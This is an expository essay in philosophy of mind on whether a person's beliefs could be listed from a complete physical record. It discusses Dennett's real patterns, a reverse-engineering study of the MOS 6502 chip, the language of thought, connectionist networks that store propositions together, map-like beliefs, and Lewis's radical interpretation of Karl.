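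In principle, someone could build a computer out of gliders and eaters and program it to play chess. William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine with such a computer inside would need about 10^13 cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be 3 kilometres across. An observer who knew the computer was playing chess could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks.

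Dennett thinks beliefs are real in the same way. Anyone can predict that a man will duck if he sees a brick coming towards him. Predicting this from the light reaching his eyes and the signals in his nerves would be hopelessly difficult.

### When two observers see different patterns

Suppose Jones describes picture E as bars with a third of the dots wrong. Brown finds a complicated pattern in what Jones treats as noise, and gets only 5% of the dots wrong. If they bet on what comes next, Brown will make fewer mistakes, but Jones can work faster and place more bets. Dennett thinks both have found real patterns, and that the choice between them depends on how much each person cares about speed, effort and accuracy.

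Dennett then imagines Jones and Brown using different sets of beliefs and desires to predict the actions of a woman called Ella. Their interpretations mostly agree but sometimes lead to different predictions, even about whether she will kill herself. Each of them is sometimes wrong, and neither can use the mistakes to improve his interpretation. Dennett holds that both interpretations could then describe real patterns, with no further fact about which one gives her real beliefs.

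Davidson compares rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the disagreement, because rival interpretations can differ over what someone will do.

With a complete physical record, the list-maker could work out what Ella will do and see which prediction is right. The list-maker could also test both interpretations in every situation she might face. But if both predicted equally well overall, or if one was simpler and the other more accurate, the record wouldn't determine which to put on the list.

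That conclusion seems to make Ella's beliefs depend too much on the observer. Dennett replies that observers can choose between real patterns but can't create them by agreeing that they exist. Many people see patterns in astrology, for example, but he notes that nobody has got rich by betting on them.

Jerry Fodor thinks something in the brain must explain why attributing beliefs works so well, just as a program that printed bars explains the bars in the pictures. Dennett made a similar picture in another way. He scattered black dots most thickly around five vertical lines, then repeatedly picked a column of three neighbouring dots at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. This produced bars with fairly sharp edges without ever printing a complete bar. A person's behaviour might likewise follow the pattern of a belief even if the brain contains no separate item for that belief.

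Dennett's test may also be too easy to pass. Someone could describe picture D as having bars nine dots wide instead of ten. This makes about 50 more dots wrong, but the whole description still needs fewer than 400 bits. By Dennett's test, the nine-dot bars are a real pattern, and so are bars eight or eleven dots wide. A slightly mistaken account of Ella's beliefs could pass in the same way. Dennett could insist on the best description, but he would then need a fixed way of weighing simplicity against accuracy, and he leaves that choice to the observer.

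Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to the reality of beliefs, and proposes a stricter test based on how hard it is to interpret a system as having a given pattern. If the system clearly has the pattern, a short program should be able to do the interpreting. A computer chip would pass, because one simple rule turns its voltages into 1s and 0s for as long as the chip runs. Putnam's rock would presumably fail, because the program would need a new entry for every minute, and those entries would have to contain the sequence that the program was supposed to find in the rock. The test still requires an agreed programming language, since someone could design a language in which the rock's entries were short.

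### Three games on a known chip

Even when one high-level description is clearly the right one, researchers may not be able to find it. Jonas and Kording tested this on the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's games console. The chip has 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. Another team had already worked out all the connections from photographs of the silicon, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip and record the activity of every transistor and wire. They ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* for ten seconds each, without player input.

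Engineers describe the chip as repeatedly fetching an instruction from memory, decoding it and carrying it out. Many instructions use an arithmetic unit, which can add numbers held in small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead to this description.

A program sorted the transistors in one region of a chip into types according to their connections. One type stored information between ticks of the chip's clock. The distinction was useful, but physically the chip has only one type of transistor.

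Neuroscientists also learn about brains by studying the effects of damage, so Jonas and Kording jammed each transistor on in turn and checked whether each of three games still produced its first picture. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while jamming any one of 186 others stopped only one. The transistors that stopped only *Donkey Kong* perform basic operations, such as parts of addition, that aren't specific to that game, so it would be a mistake to call them "Donkey Kong transistors". Three years earlier, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* had imagined a similar mistake. A neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer and discovers that the video card is necessary for a working display, but still doesn't know how a computer works.

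In another test, Jonas and Kording looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, much as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to a particular feature of an image. They found a few whose activity was strongly related to the brightness, but none of the five they present as examples is directly involved in setting it.

They also averaged the activity in different areas of the chip and found rhythms much like those in brains. The rhythms were by-products of the computation and revealed little about it. Next they estimated which areas influenced one another by checking whether past activity in one area helped predict activity in another. This method correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers when the chip ran *Pitfall*.

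Finally, they summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors during *Space Invaders* with six underlying signals. Two of the signals matched different phases of the chip's clock, and another matched its switching between reading and writing memory. These are good candidates for real patterns in Dennett's sense, because they summarise a huge amount of data. But neither these signals nor the other results revealed the chip's cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions.

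Some neuroscientists doubt that the chip can teach them much about brains. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading", while Anthony Zador is more sympathetic. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the chip differs from a brain in many ways, but several of these differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has far fewer parts than a human brain, and its behaviour involves no randomness. However, they only recorded the games starting up, and they say that running one simple operation at a time would have made the results more informative. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* also points out that nobody knows whether a hierarchy of modules, like the chip's, can summarise how a brain works.

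*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) responds to the study by proposing a clearer goal, which is to find a faithful and concise summary of a circuit. A complete simulation isn't concise, so it doesn't count. Jonas and Kording had one from the start, and it didn't give them the engineers' description. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that researchers who study artificial neural networks are now repeating the mistake by mapping correlations without first specifying how the system is organised.

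*Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* takes up the challenge with a real circuit, a group of fewer than 100 neurons that tracks which way a fruit fly's head is pointing. The researchers worked out the circuit's effective structure, then searched for connection strengths that would make it work as a "ring attractor", in which activity settles at one place on a ring of neurons and moves round as the fly turns. They already knew the circuit's function and what kind of mechanism to look for. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched the chip for adders in the same way if they had known it contained them. For a belief such as "the office is in King Street", neuroscientists have no comparable mechanism to search for.

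## Looking for beliefs as separate items in the state

The simplest way to list someone's beliefs would be to find each one recorded as a separate item in their brain. Anyone who knew where these items were and how to decode them could then copy them out. One well-known theory of the mind implies that something like this could work, at least for stored beliefs.

### Sentences in the head

Jerry Fodor set out the theory in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He held that people think in an inner language that has words and grammar but isn't any spoken language. On this theory, to believe that p is to have an inner sentence that means p and works the way beliefs do. The philosopher Tim Crane notes that defenders of the theory mean literally that people have such sentences in their heads.

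Philosophers say that a sentence of this kind is in the person's "belief box", a metaphor meaning that the brain uses the sentence as a belief, for example in reasoning or in working out how to get something the person wants. Sydney walks to the fridge if "there is beer in the fridge" is in her belief box, but she may walk to the shop if the sentence is only in her "desire box".

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that, on this view, mental processes depend on the syntax of the inner sentences, that is, the form and arrangement of their symbols. Suppose a woman's belief box contains "if there is snow in the mountains, the train will be late", and looking out of the window adds "there is snow in the mountains". A mechanism that looks for pairs of sentences with the forms "if A, then B" and "A" can then add "B" without understanding snow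 or trains, and so she comes to believe that the train will be late.

If the theory is right, the list-maker has a fairly definite job. Anyone who has learned how the symbols differ physically and what each one means can read sentences that nobody has read before, because their meaning depends only on their words and grammar. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, guessed that a million well-organised pieces of knowledge would be enough for a very great intelligence. At 50 lines to a page, a million entries would take up 20,000 pages. (Tacit beliefs would still need a rule for deriving them.)

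In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975; reprinted in *Brainstorms*, 1981), Dennett asks what would have to be true for someone to read a person's beliefs as sentences written in the brain. The code would need a grammar, and its symbols would have to differ physically in ways that an instrument could detect. The brain would need a mechanism that used the sentences to control behaviour. The sentences would also have to be mostly consistent and fit what the person says and does. Otherwise they would not be the person's beliefs, even if finding them were as remarkable as finding the Lord's Prayer spelled out in freckles on a man's back.

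A code without a grammar could still carry information. A row of nine light bulbs has 512 patterns of on and off, so it can represent the numbers from 0 to 511. If the patterns follow binary notation, anyone who knows binary can read them all. But if someone assigned the numbers at random, an observer who had learned 500 of the patterns still couldn't tell which numbers the other 12 stood for. A brain with a random code like this would contain separate items, but the list-maker would have to work out the meaning of each one individually.

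### The brother in Cleveland

Someone who can read the brain's code should also be able to write in it. Dennett imagines a surgeon who tries to give a man called Tom a single false belief, "I have an older brother living in Cleveland", and who can do any rewiring this requires. Later, a friend asks Tom whether he has any brothers or sisters. Tom mentions the brother in Cleveland, and the friend asks what the brother's name is.

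Tom may wonder why he said he had a brother, since he has none. In that case, the surgeon gave him an urge to say something, and it vanished as soon as he thought about it. Or Tom may insist both that he is an only child and that he has an older brother in Cleveland. Dennett thinks the surgeon would then have damaged Tom's ability to reason without giving him the belief.

Joan Straumanis suggested a third outcome to Dennett, and said there was some experimental evidence for it. Tom might unconsciously make up other beliefs to protect the new one. In a later version of the story, Big Think's *Why We Can't Think Outside the Belief Box*, the patient says his brother is called Alfonso and drives a taxi. People with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, sometimes invent details like these to fill gaps in their memory. Tom might then really believe he has a brother, but he would also have acquired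 many other beliefs.

In 1975 Dennett concluded that the surgeon could implant this belief only by implanting many others that fit with it. He added that the story didn't show that implanting beliefs was impossible, or that brains contained no inner sentences. In the Big Think version he goes further and takes the story to show that beliefs, unlike sentences, don't come in separate units.

A defender of the language of thought can accept the limited conclusion. A sentence that Tom disowns at the first question doesn't work as a belief, so it was never in his belief box. The example is also an unusually hard one, because a lifetime of memories tells Tom that he is an only child. Suppose instead that he has an older brother, Frank, and has lost touch with him. Adding "Frank lives in Cleveland" would disturb very little, and a cousin could do it just by telling him. (Researchers have since created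 false memories in mice, though of something much simpler than a brother.)

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) describes a similar case. Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten only that the car keys are in the fridge. Nobody could have that belief without knowing something about keys and fridges, but someone with that knowledge can apparently gain or lose the belief on its own. Similarly, a piece of carved wood is a bishop only as part of a chess set, but a player can take it off the board without moving any other piece.

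### The early queen and Balzac's wedding

"A Cure for the Common Code?", Dennett's review of Fodor's book, describes a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early without any instruction to do so. The designer of a rival program told Dennett that the first program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board.

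Fodor had proposed that having an attitude to a proposition is standing in a certain computational relation to an inner formula. If the program really has this attitude to its queen, the proposal is wrong, because the program contains no such formula.

A defender can reply that the program has a habit rather than a belief. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor held that a thought must be explicitly represented to cause anything. The program calculates which move is best in each position, and "get the queen out early" is an onlooker's summary of the results. Similarly, a driver who looks up the quickest route each morning may avoid the ring road every Monday without any opinion about Mondays. By contrast, a beginner who has read that she should move her queen early, and remembers this on her third move, has a stored item that affects what she does, and a complete physical record would show it.

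The defender has to treat people in the same way. Suppose a manager always gives the important work to men because of many small habits of attention, and she has no stored sentence about men's ability. On the defender's view, the manager's list of beliefs includes nothing about men's ability. Her female colleagues might reasonably think the list leaves out what matters most.

A person can also store a sentence without believing it. In Chekhov's *Three Sisters*, a character reads aloud that Balzac was married in Berdichev. The sentence stuck in Dennett's mind, and he would have repeated it if someone had offered him a thousand dollars to say where Balzac married, but he didn't count it among his beliefs. For the same reason, finding the pledge of allegiance stored in a man's brain would not show that he was a patriot.

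A person's knowledge also can't all be in the form of sentences. The brain has to retrieve the right sentences and draw conclusions from them. If it needed more stored sentences as instructions for doing this, it would need others for using those, and so on for ever. Some of its know-how must be built into it, like the mechanism that worked out that the train would be late. Defenders of the language of thought can agree, but that know-how won't appear in a list of sentences.

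Dennett thinks inner sentences are more plausible for judgements, the thoughts that occur to people at particular moments. Judgements come one at a time and aren't ambiguous. If it occurs to someone that our mothers bore us, she knows whether she is thinking of birth or of boredom. But a judgement can be a poor guide to what the person believes. Dennett's example is Sam, an art critic who promotes his son's bad paintings. Even if Sam's last thought is that he fathered a great artist, he may be deceiving himself.

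### Mrs T

An item can also stay in place while the entry for it becomes false. Stephen Stich gives an example in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*. Mrs T, a real woman, had worked for his family when he was a child. The assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 had shocked her as a young woman, and she still often talked about it in her sixties. In her seventies she began to lose her memory. She forgot where she had left her knitting, then the difference between the Senate and the House, and eventually who George Washington was.

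A few weeks before she died, someone asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she answered that he was assassinated. But she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or what dying was. Nearly everyone Stich told about the case said that by then she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated.

Stich supposes, for simplicity, that Mrs T had lost only memories and could reason as well as ever. The inner sentence "McKinley was assassinated" might then have survived unchanged. If someone had restored the sentence "people who are assassinated die", the two would have combined as they always had, and she would have concluded that McKinley was dead. So a theory that identifies a belief by how its inner sentence would interact with others has to count her as still believing that McKinley was assassinated. Stich concludes that what someone believes depends partly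 on the other beliefs they actually have, a view philosophers call holism.

If holism is right, the list-maker can't decide whether a belief belongs on the list without looking at related beliefs. It is also unclear when the belief that McKinley was assassinated should have come off Mrs T's list. Presumably she could still believe it after forgetting how long a president's term lasts, but not after forgetting what death is. Other cases have no clear answer. Stich's eight-year-old son would say that E = mc², and Stich was strongly inclined to deny that the boy believed what a physicist believes. But the boy's inner sentence might already have been able to interact with a physicist's other beliefs, if he had had them.

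A defender of separate items could say that only a few related beliefs matter. Perhaps nobody can have beliefs about assassination without knowing that it is a kind of killing, so the list-maker could check for that belief and ignore the rest. But Quine argued that there is no principled way to decide which beliefs are essential. Fodor came to hold that a symbol gets its meaning from its causal connections to things in the world, whatever other sentences are in the box. On that view, Mrs T could still believe that McKinley was assassinated even if she could not use the belief. This keeps the entries separate, but nearly everyone denies that she has the belief.

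Stich had a different explanation. In *Reply to Egan*, he recalls that his 1983 account treated descriptions of people's beliefs as vague, dependent on context, and sensitive to how far the person described shares the describer's outlook. To say that Mrs T believes that McKinley was assassinated is roughly to say that she is in a state like the one that would lead the speaker to say so. By the end, her state was too different from the speaker's for that description to fit. On this account, a physicist and a schoolteacher could list different beliefs for the same child without either misreading the child's brain.

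### Sixteen propositions in one network

The language of thought hypothesis could also be wrong in a simpler way, if brains don't store beliefs separately. Ramsey and colleagues argue that people ordinarily assume they do. In their example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He could have used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and people ordinarily assume there is a fact about which he used.

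Ramsey and colleagues call this assumption "propositional modularity". It means that beliefs are states with meanings, cause actions and other beliefs, and are separate enough for one to be active while another is inactive. Older computer models of memory fit this description. In a "semantic network", for instance, each proposition has its own node with links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing the rest of the memory.

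Ramsey and colleagues then built a model that doesn't seem to fit. It came from connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units. Each unit has a numerical activation, which affects other units through connections of different strengths, or weights. Their model, Network A, had 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. Every unit was connected to every unit in the next layer, which makes 16 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 68 weights. The hidden and output units also each had a bias, a number added to their total input, so the network had 73 adjustable numbers.

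The network's task was to sort 16 propositions into true and false.

| Animal | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have | fur, paws, fleas, legs | scales, fins |
| Cats have | fur, paws, fleas | gills, fins |
| Fish have | scales, fins, gills | legs, fleas |

Each proposition had a code of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. The code for "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. The researchers trained the network by back-propagation, which compares the output with the correct answer and adjusts all the weights and biases slightly to reduce the error. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

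Network A had therefore stored information about all 16 propositions. But each answer depended on many weights, biases and hidden units, and each of these helped produce many answers. No part of the network represented "dogs have fur" and nothing else. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether that piece of information played a role when the network answered a question about cats.

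They trained Network B in the same way on the same propositions plus one more, "fish have eggs". It differed from Network A in many places, and they could not identify any part of the difference as the new proposition. (If the two networks started from different random weights, as is usual, many of the differences would have appeared even without the extra proposition.) Both networks had the information that dogs have fur, as would countless others trained on slightly different lists, but their units and weights had nothing in common that could serve as the belief that dogs have fur.

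If human memory works like this, Ramsey and colleagues argue, there are no beliefs as people commonly understand them. This position is called eliminativism. Its best-known defender, Paul Churchland, quoted in Lancaster University's *Eliminativism*, expected neuroscience to replace the common-sense picture of the mind altogether. When a theory fails, scientists sometimes conclude that the thing it described doesn't exist, as they did with caloric, the fluid that was supposed to explain heat. In other cases the thing is real and the theory was wrong about it, as Ptolemy's was about the planets. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no general rule separates the two kinds of case, but they think beliefs would be rejected as caloric was, because nothing in the network is enough like a belief.

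Their argument is conditional, and they don't claim that brains are like Network A. They point out that anyone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can use the same argument to conclude that brains must work in some other way.

### Spread out but separable

Some critics, including Dennett, doubted that anyone could train such a network on thousands of propositions. Developers have since removed that doubt by training language models on vast amounts of text with the same basic method. Another objection is that people can learn one fact at a time. Henry needs to hear only once that the keys are in the fridge, while Network A would need retraining. Ramsey and colleagues reply that their claim is conditional, so it still stands if brains turn out to be unlike their network.

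A more serious objection is that the network might store its propositions separately in a way nobody has noticed. A word processor can scatter one sentence across many memory addresses, and someone who understood the system could still erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they can't rule out such storage in the network and that it would seriously undermine their argument, but they think it is up to their critics to find it.

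A tiny network shows that the idea makes sense. It has two inputs, two outputs and four weights, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The input (1, 1) stands for "dog" and the output (2, 4) for "barks", while the input (1, −1) stands for "cat" and the output (6, 2) for "purrs".

| What the network stores | Weights to output 1 | Weights to output 2 | Output for "dog" | Output for "cat" |
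|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs bark | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | (2, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Cats purr | 3, −3 | 1, −1 | (0, 0) | (6, 2) |
| Both | 4, −2 | 3, 1 | (2, 4) | (6, 2) |

Each weight in the bottom row is the sum of the weights above it, so every weight helps to store both facts. Yet subtracting the "cats purr" weights removes that fact and leaves the response to "dog" unchanged, because the codes for "dog" and "cat" don't interfere with each other. Network A's codes overlap heavily ("dogs have fur" and "dogs have paws" match in 12 of their 16 places), and its hidden units add a further complication, so it is uncertain whether anyone could subtract a single proposition from it. However, researchers have since had some success in editing single facts in language models.

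Other critics suggested that the belief is the pattern of activity across the hidden units. For "dogs have fur", the pattern in Network A was (21, 75, 73, 12), a point in four-dimensional space. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last longer than patterns of activity. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials while rarely thinking about it, but a network has only one pattern of activity at a time. A disposition to produce the pattern would last, but they don't see how one such disposition could play a part in Clouseau's reasoning while another didn't.

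Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel challenged that last step in 1994 with a network they described as a counterexample to the claim that two representations sharing the same units and connections must both be active whenever either is. The tiny network illustrates how one might be active without the other. When the input is "dog", the "cats purr" weights contribute 3 − 3 to one output and 1 − 1 to the other, so they add nothing to either. The output is the same as if the network had never learned about cats. One could still object that all four weights are in use, and common sense is too imprecise to determine whether that makes the information about cats active.

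Andy Clark objected in 1990 that networks with very different weights can be alike at a higher level of description. For example, the network NETtalk learned to turn written English into speech sounds. Its designers trained it from several random starting points and got different weights each time. But when they grouped the patterns of hidden activity by similarity, they found much the same groups, with vowels separate from consonants. Networks that have learned that dogs have fur might be alike in a similar way. However, the groups consist of passing patterns of activity, so they are a better guide to what a network is processing than to what it has stored. Stich later called one of Clark's proposals clever but still disagreed with him.

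### Does common sense care about storage?

Several philosophers think the argument goes wrong at the start, because in everyday talk about beliefs, people aren't claiming anything about how brains store them. Radu Bogdan argues that common-sense psychology isn't committed to any definite architecture of the mind. He sees it as a social practice of gathering and sharing information about other people rather than an early attempt at science. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, notes that quantum physics doesn't vindicate the common-sense picture of tables and chairs, but this doesn't imply that tables and chairs don't exist. Saidel similarly argues in *What Price Neurophilosophy?* that we shouldn't abandon classical genetics just because it doesn't reduce neatly to molecular genetics.

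Dispositionalists can say much the same, since a brain could support all the right dispositions without a separate item for each belief. They still have to explain the Clouseau case. They could ask what he would have concluded if he had known nothing about the hotel. If he would still have decided that the butler was lying, he didn't need his belief about the hotel. But this doesn't show whether he used it, because either belief might have been enough on its own.

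Defenders of the language of thought can also reply that a network might be the machinery on which inner sentences run, just as a word processor runs on transistors. Ramsey and colleagues exclude this case by stipulating that their argument covers only networks meant as models of thinking itself. For a real brain, researchers would have to find out whether there are sentences at a higher level, and they couldn't tell at a glance from a list of connection strengths.

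Stich later gave up the case against belief. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, argue that "folk psychology" can mean either the things people generally say about minds or whatever in people's heads lets them predict one another. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), Stich argues that even if common-sense psychology is badly mistaken, it doesn't follow that beliefs don't exist. Whether "belief" picks out anything depends on how words refer, and philosophers disagree about that.

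### Beliefs as a map

A brain could also represent the world with something like a map, rather than with inner sentences or an uninterpretable tangle. David Lewis, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, and Elisabeth Camp have all defended this view of some or all of a person's beliefs. A map has parts that mean something, such as the dot for a town, and a cartographer can rearrange them to represent different situations. But a map doesn't need a separate mark for each fact, as with the map of the solar system.

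Suppose a woman's brain contains a map of three towns. On the map, Brill is 4 kilometres east of Ashby, and Corley is 3 kilometres north of Brill. She then learns that Corley is really 3 kilometres north of Ashby, so her brain moves only the dot for Corley, 4 kilometres west.

| Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from Ashby to Brill | 4 km | 4 km |
| Distance from Brill to Corley | 3 km | 5 km |
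| Distance from Ashby to Corley | 5 km | 3 km |
| Direction of Corley from Ashby | North-east | North |
| Direction of Corley from Brill | North | North-west |
| Nearest town to Ashby | Brill | Corley |
| Nearest town to Brill | Corley | Ashby |

One change to the map has altered six of the seven entries, and her brain didn't have to infer any of them from the others. With inner sentences, her brain would have had to work out each consequence or leave an outdated sentence in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this in favour of maps, because people don't seem to make so many inferences every time they learn something. This may also explain why Tom's surgeon had such trouble. If Tom's knowledge of his family is like a family tree, adding a brother to it also gives him the beliefs that he isn't an only child and that his daughter has an uncle.

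There is no good answer to how many beliefs the woman changed. She changed one if the list-maker counts the positions of towns, two if they count distances, and six if they count lines in the table. Adding the line "Corley is more than 4 kilometres from Brill" would make it seven. The map doesn't determine how many beliefs she has altogether, either. A map of 100 towns has 100 dots but gives 4,950 distances between pairs of towns, and moving one dot can change 99 of them. A complete physical record would show where every dot was, but not which count was right.

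Conflicting beliefs are hard to represent on a map. Nobody could draw Lewis's three beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway on one map, so if beliefs were stored as maps, his brain would have needed at least two and some way of choosing between them. Inner sentences can contradict one another without this. It is also hard to see how an ordinary map could show a conditional belief, such as that the meeting will be on Tuesday if the ferry is cancelled.

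Maps and sentences may differ less than they seem to. A computer can store the three towns' coordinates as three sentences and calculate the distances on request. Some philosophers doubt that the distinction matters much. A brain might also use several formats for different purposes. If a list-maker did find a map, it would be sensible to catalogue the map itself, with instructions for reading it, rather than write out everything it shows.

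## Assigning beliefs to the whole system at once

If a brain doesn't store beliefs as separate items, we can still look for the whole set of beliefs and desires that makes the best sense of the person. David Lewis thought that common sense gives more guidance about the whole set than about its parts. "The contentful unit is the entire system of beliefs and desires," he wrote in 1994, leaving open whether the system divides into smaller pieces. Lewis worked out the details over two decades, and Elliott pieces them together in *Radical Misinterpretation*.

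### The problem of Karl

Lewis imagines a subject called Karl. The list-maker has a complete physical record of Karl, including his past and the light and sound that reach him, but starts with no information about his mind. From this record, the list-maker has to work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what the sentences of his language mean. The list should give each belief in both the list-maker's language and Karl's.

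Lewis's entries have the form "Karl believes, to degree d, at time t, the proposition that this sentence expresses in context c". For example, Karl might believe to degree 0.9, at noon on 3 March, that his train is late. The degree allows for doubt, and the time allows for changes of mind. The context matters because "it is raining here" expresses one proposition in Oslo and another in Cairo. Desires have degrees too, although their zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. (Chalmers suggests a similar format for AI systems.)

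This format has trouble with beliefs about oneself. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, considers a case in which Karl thinks that he himself is a fool, thinks that Karl is not, and concludes that he can't be Karl. A man with amnesia might reason this way after reading about himself in a newspaper. "Karl believes that Karl is a fool" would then be false, so the list-maker has to record the belief in the first person, as "I am a fool".

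Lewis gives six constraints to rule out bad lists. He takes them from common knowledge about people because he thinks this knowledge gives words like "belief" and "desire" their meaning.

The principle of rationalisation is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up at a bus stop, his beliefs and desires should make raising it a good idea at that moment. More exactly, his action should have the highest expected utility of all the actions he could take. The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible results, weighted by how likely Karl thinks each one is.

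This principle is easy to satisfy. Karl may want to catch the bus and believe that raising his arm will stop it, or he may want to annoy the driver and believe that drivers hate raised arms. The philosopher Robert Williams describes an extreme case, which Elliott discusses. Someone could interpret a woman as always certain that she can do only what she actually does. Her action would then always be her best option, because it would be the only one she believed she had.

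The principle of charity rules out most such readings. It requires the list-maker to interpret Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to, by the list-maker's own standards. Lewis prefers to allow for Karl's life history and attribute to him the mistakes the list-maker would have made with the same evidence, rather than simply give him the list-maker's opinions wherever possible. If Karl has seen buses stop for raised arms all his life, he probably believes that this one will too. The list-maker also has to allow for the effects of upbringing, which may have made Karl quicker to generalise than the list-maker, or fonder of certain foods.

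The remaining constraints concern language. Truthfulness requires the meanings on the list to fit how Karl and the people around him use their sentences. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want to avoid shouting it when there is no lion, and should believe there is one when he hears someone else shout it. Generativity requires a finite and preferably simple set of rules for working out what each sentence means. Manifestation requires that what Karl could be made to say match what he believes, unless he has a reason for secrecy. The triangle principle requires his beliefs to be the same whether they are expressed in his language or in ours. If "ownsnay isyay itewhay" means that snow is white, he should believe it to the same degree under either wording.

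Lewis favoured working out Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating his speech as just more behaviour to explain. Next would come the meanings of Karl's sentences, and then his beliefs as expressed in his own language. If this order didn't work, someone with unlimited time could try every combination of beliefs, desires and meanings and keep the one that best satisfied the six constraints.

### A yawl and a rabbit

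Donald Davidson's work prompted Lewis's paper. As Chalmers explains, Davidson's interpreter can use only facts about behaviour, while Lewis's can use all the physical facts. Davidson was especially interested in which sentences a speaker accepts as true, and in what circumstances.

Whether someone accepts a sentence depends on what it means to them and on what they believe. In an example of Davidson's, a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands.) The friend may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he may use the word "yawl" for ketches. Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) argues that an interpreter therefore has to work out beliefs and meanings together. Charity makes this possible. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably isn't wrong about the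 boat, so he probably uses the word differently.

Lewis thought Davidson's approach relied too much on speech and too little on what people do without speaking. Davidson's evidence might leave a question open even if the full physical facts settled it.

W. V. Quine had argued earlier that more than one translation can fit everything a person says. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate the word as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part". Pointing won't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but the local phrase for "is the same as" might mean "belongs to the same animal as".

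Quine thought that whole sentences could also have rival translations that fitted all the evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it follows that no way of determining what a person means and believes can be uniquely correct. Lewis agreed that the meanings of whole sentences don't settle the meanings of their words, but he hoped that the sentences themselves would have definite meanings.

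Uncertainty about what words refer to may make little difference to a list of beliefs. "There is a rabbit" and "there are undetached rabbit parts" are true in the same circumstances, so anyone who identifies propositions with sets of possible worlds can list them as one belief. Someone who distinguishes propositions more finely would have to choose between them.

### What the Martians would miss

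Dennett's intentional stance can be used on things that don't speak, because its test is whether attributing beliefs to something helps predict what it will do. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) chooses which beliefs and desires to attribute by working out what the thing ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want.

To work out someone's beliefs, Dennett starts with the truths that matter to them and that their experience has made available. A man in a lecture hall could count how many people are wearing glasses and how many are wearing trousers, but he probably has no belief about the ratio, because he has no reason to care. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually involves many true beliefs. Someone who wrongly believes there is a snake on a bar stool may correctly believe that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. As for desires,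 people generally want to survive, eat, be comfortable and avoid pain, and they want whatever they think will help them do so.

Dennett warns that language can make attitudes seem more exact than they are. A customer who orders baked beans doesn't want a particular number of beans, but he could give a number if the waiter insisted. Similarly, a sentence on the list may be more precise than the belief it describes.

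The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Martians who could predict every movement of a human body from the laws of physics would not need to attribute beliefs to anyone. Perhaps, then, people are believers only from the point of view of less intelligent observers. Dennett had invited this objection by writing in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour.

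He later replied that the Martians would miss a real pattern. Suppose they predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords will move as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. The stockbroker could have placed the order through any of countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't realise this, they have missed something true about the market.

Dennett also imagines a contest in which a Martian and a human overhear Mrs Gardner on the phone. She learns that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. To reach the same prediction, the Martian has to calculate far more, including how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a crash. The human's success would look like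 magic to a Martian who knew nothing about beliefs and desires.

Dennett concludes that people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that its success is an objective matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs, on this kind of view, to the equator. The Congo is on the equator even though no red stripe runs through the country.

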